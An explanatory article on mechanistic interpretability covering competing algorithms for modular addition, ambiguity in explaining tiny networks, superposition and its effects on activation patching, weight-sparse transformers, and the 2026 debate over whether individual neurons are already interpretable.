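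Both kinds of network answer correctly, but their logits distinguish them, because only the Pizza's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the network's settings could change which algorithm it used, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that such solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use the same algorithm then depends on how detailed the description is. The detail matters for patching, because a circuit diagram of the Clock would predict the wrong effects in a Pizza network.

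### Many explanations of one tiny network

Even a single network can have several explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They tried two strategies:

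- **Find a circuit, then interpret it.** They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had more than 500 consistent readings in terms of logic gates. A neuron's activation is a number, and a researcher has to decide which values count as "true".
- **Choose an algorithm, then look for it.** XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The team used patching to test whether groups of neurons behaved like the steps of such an algorithm. More than one algorithm passed, and one algorithm could match several different groups.

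The network has only one set of weights, so the ambiguity comes from the criteria for explaining it. An explanation qualifies if its circuit reproduces the output, or if its neurons respond to patches as a variable should, and many explanations meet these criteria. XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs. A task with more inputs provides more chances to rule out a wrong explanation.

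A method can also find structure that training did not create. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis flagged areas as responding to human emotions because it did not correct for testing so many areas at once. Similarly, several kinds of interpretability methods, including causal ones, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An untrained network of the same design is an easy one to include.

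### Why 432 parameters can be harder than 200,000

The modular addition network has more than 200,000 parameters. The recurrent network in AlgZoo that the Alignment Research Center could not fully explain has 432. It reads ten numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest. Its 16 neurons update at each step by

$$h_t = \text{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + u x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the new number and $h_{t-1}$ holds the neurons' previous values. $W$ has 256 weights, $u$ has 16, and another 160 turn the final values into ten scores.

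The smallest version has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. It is manageable partly because its answer depends only on the direction of the point $(x_1, x_2)$. The network has no constant terms, so doubling both inputs doubles every score and leaves the answer unchanged. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, every direction is equally likely, and an error rate of 1 in 13,000 means the network is wrong in about 0.03 degrees of the full circle. An analyst can find those directions from the weights.

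With 16 neurons and ten steps, the network applies ReLU 160 times, each time either passing a value or blocking it. That allows up to $2^{160}$ patterns, each with its own linear formula. Most can never occur, but far too many remain to examine one by one. Modular addition has a regular structure that lets a few cosines cover every case, but finding the second-largest number may have no equally compact description in terms of the trained neurons.

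Nanda and colleagues explained the main computation and treated the remainder as noise. The Alignment Research Center wants an explanation precise enough to predict how often the network fails, which may depend on that remainder. A small network can be searched completely, but its algorithm may not be one that a person would recognise.

### What superposition does to a patch

The usual explanation for messy neurons is superposition, in which a network has more features than dimensions. In the simplest case, two features share one number. Suppose a network stores

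$$x = \text{landmark} - \text{recipe}$$

where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A later neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ detects landmarks, and one that computes $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ detects recipes. This works perfectly if a text never contains both. If it does, the features cancel and neither neuron responds. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and found that they put features at opposite ends of one direction like this when the features were rarely active.

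Features can also spread over several neurons. If each feature gets a different pair of neurons, four neurons can represent six features. For example, "landmark" switches on neurons 1 and 2, and a later neuron detects it with the same AND gate as in the Nobel circuit, $\text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$. All six detectors work without error as long as only one feature is present at a time.

We now patch one neuron at a time. The clean prompt contains a landmark, and the corrupted prompt contains a different feature, which may or may not share a neuron with "landmark". The table shows the landmark detector's output.

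| Patch | Other feature uses neurons 1 and 3 | Other feature uses neurons 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no patch | 1 | 1 |
| Noise neuron 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise neuron 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, no patch | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise neuron 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise neuron 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first column, neuron 1 appears irrelevant because it is on in both prompts, and neuron 2 appears to carry the landmark alone. In the second column, both neurons are necessary and neither is sufficient alone, although the network is the same. Denoising neuron 2 in the first column also leaves neurons 1, 2 and 3 on, which triggers the detector for the pair 2 and 3, a feature that neither prompt contains. Patching the pair together would be cleaner, but the researcher first has to know which neurons belong together.

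Many researchers stopped using single neurons as the unit of analysis because so many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding for this reason. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and other trained substitutes to recover the features.

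### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. This makes it hard for a model to spread a feature over many neurons, because each neuron has only a few connections.

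They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many parts of the model as possible while the model still performed the task well. They fixed each removed part at its average activation. When sparse and ordinary models were equally good at predicting code in general, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

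One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening mark. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other's activation tells single marks from double ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks for the position where the first neuron responded.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there, and the model predicts the matching mark.

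This circuit is close in size to the Nobel circuit, but it was learned in training. Its parts could do the task with the rest of the model held at its average values, and the full model failed at the task when they were removed.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a nested list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text. Two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among a hundred give only 0.02, so the researchers predicted that the model would close too few brackets on long lists, and it did. Predicting an error on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing correct answers, because many wrong explanations can also reproduce them.

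Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and circuit simplicity, but the researchers could not keep circuits this simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Tasks that involve tracking a variable's type had larger circuits, which they only partly explained. They also tried to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones so that a change in one carries over to the other, but those results are preliminary.

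The experiment shows that much of the messiness in ordinary models is unnecessary for the tasks. But an ordinary model may not contain the same circuits, even in a messier form, because models trained under different constraints may learn different algorithms, as the Clock and Pizza networks did.

### The case that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped popularise the idea that neurons are tangled but now thinks it was mostly wrong. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence.

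Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, whose last layer once seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. The smaller ones used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons, the small versions should have combined unrelated things in single neurons.

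Neurons in most current language models multiply two numbers, so their activations can be positive or negative, and the two signs, called poles, can mean different things. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

On this account, much of what looks like a mixture of ideas in a neuron began as one idea and expanded to related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" during training later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

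These figures depend on judgements about how to treat weak activations and what counts as one thing, as Cammarata notes. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so we can't infer from this contrast how much cleaner the networks themselves became.

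Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of MLP neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

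Random text is an easy comparison because almost none of it matches a description such as "Colorado". In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that really have several unrelated roles.

### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by studying what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always the same vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. Earlier work mostly judged neurons by the inputs that activate them.

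In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes "John" as output. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron that contributed one concept on one prompt and another on the next would not be counted. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

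The "John" neuron also shows that a neuron with a clean output can be part of a circuit that isn't clean, because two facts use it. Ablating it could weaken the model's recall of both. A researcher can't tell from its activation alone which fact the model is recalling, and still has to find what activates it in each case.

Facts are still spread across neurons in this work. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts. The way models store facts therefore looks less arbitrary than it did to Google DeepMind's team, who could not trace the lookup of an athlete's sport to particular neurons, but this work doesn't supply the step-by-step mechanism they were looking for.

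### Objections

Cammarata's essay attracted wide attention and some sharp replies. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

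Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't directly conflict, because a person could know the main role of most neurons in a network and still be unable to explain how the whole network computes its output. AlgZoo's 432-parameter network is a small example. Some of its 16 neurons have clear roles, but knowing those roles doesn't explain the whole network.

Other critics repeated the measurements. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token if its loss could rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

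| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. These counts are compatible with the claim that each neuron has one job, but they mean that a full account of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of jobs. A circuit for one narrow behaviour can be far smaller, because it doesn't have to preserve everything else the model predicts.

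inneratom-ai also suspects that mixture-of-experts models look cleaner than they are. The model sorts tokens before the neurons see them, so each neuron meets a narrower range of inputs. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The check has not yet covered the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

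### Clean neurons, tangled connections

A circuit also needs edges, and these can be misleading even if every node is clear. Neurons connect through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. Suppose a "Texas" neuron writes $(1, 0)$ to a stream with two dimensions, and an "Austin" neuron reads along $(1, 0)$, so their connection has a strength of 1. A "violin" neuron that writes $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a connection of 0.6 to "Austin" because the directions overlap, even if that connection serves no purpose in the network.

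*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had already seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku that many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens, so the connections between them went unused. To examine the problem closely, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or hurts.

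Patching partly avoids this problem. If "violin" is never active when "Austin" matters, patching between ordinary prompts will show no effect from the weight connecting them. Someone who reads the circuit directly from the weights, as is possible with the Nobel circuit or a compiled program, would have to remove the false connections first. An interference weight that does affect ordinary prompts will correctly appear in patching results, because the model's output depends on it even though it serves no purpose.

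Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that networks use something like superposition in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in their MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that using it everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra features. This is still a hypothesis, but it would reconcile the 2026 findings on neurons with the evidence of interference between features.

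Neurons can be useful before anyone has mapped their connections. A neuron can help detect a topic if it responds to roughly the right things, and can help steer a model if it adds roughly the right vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. As detectors, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.
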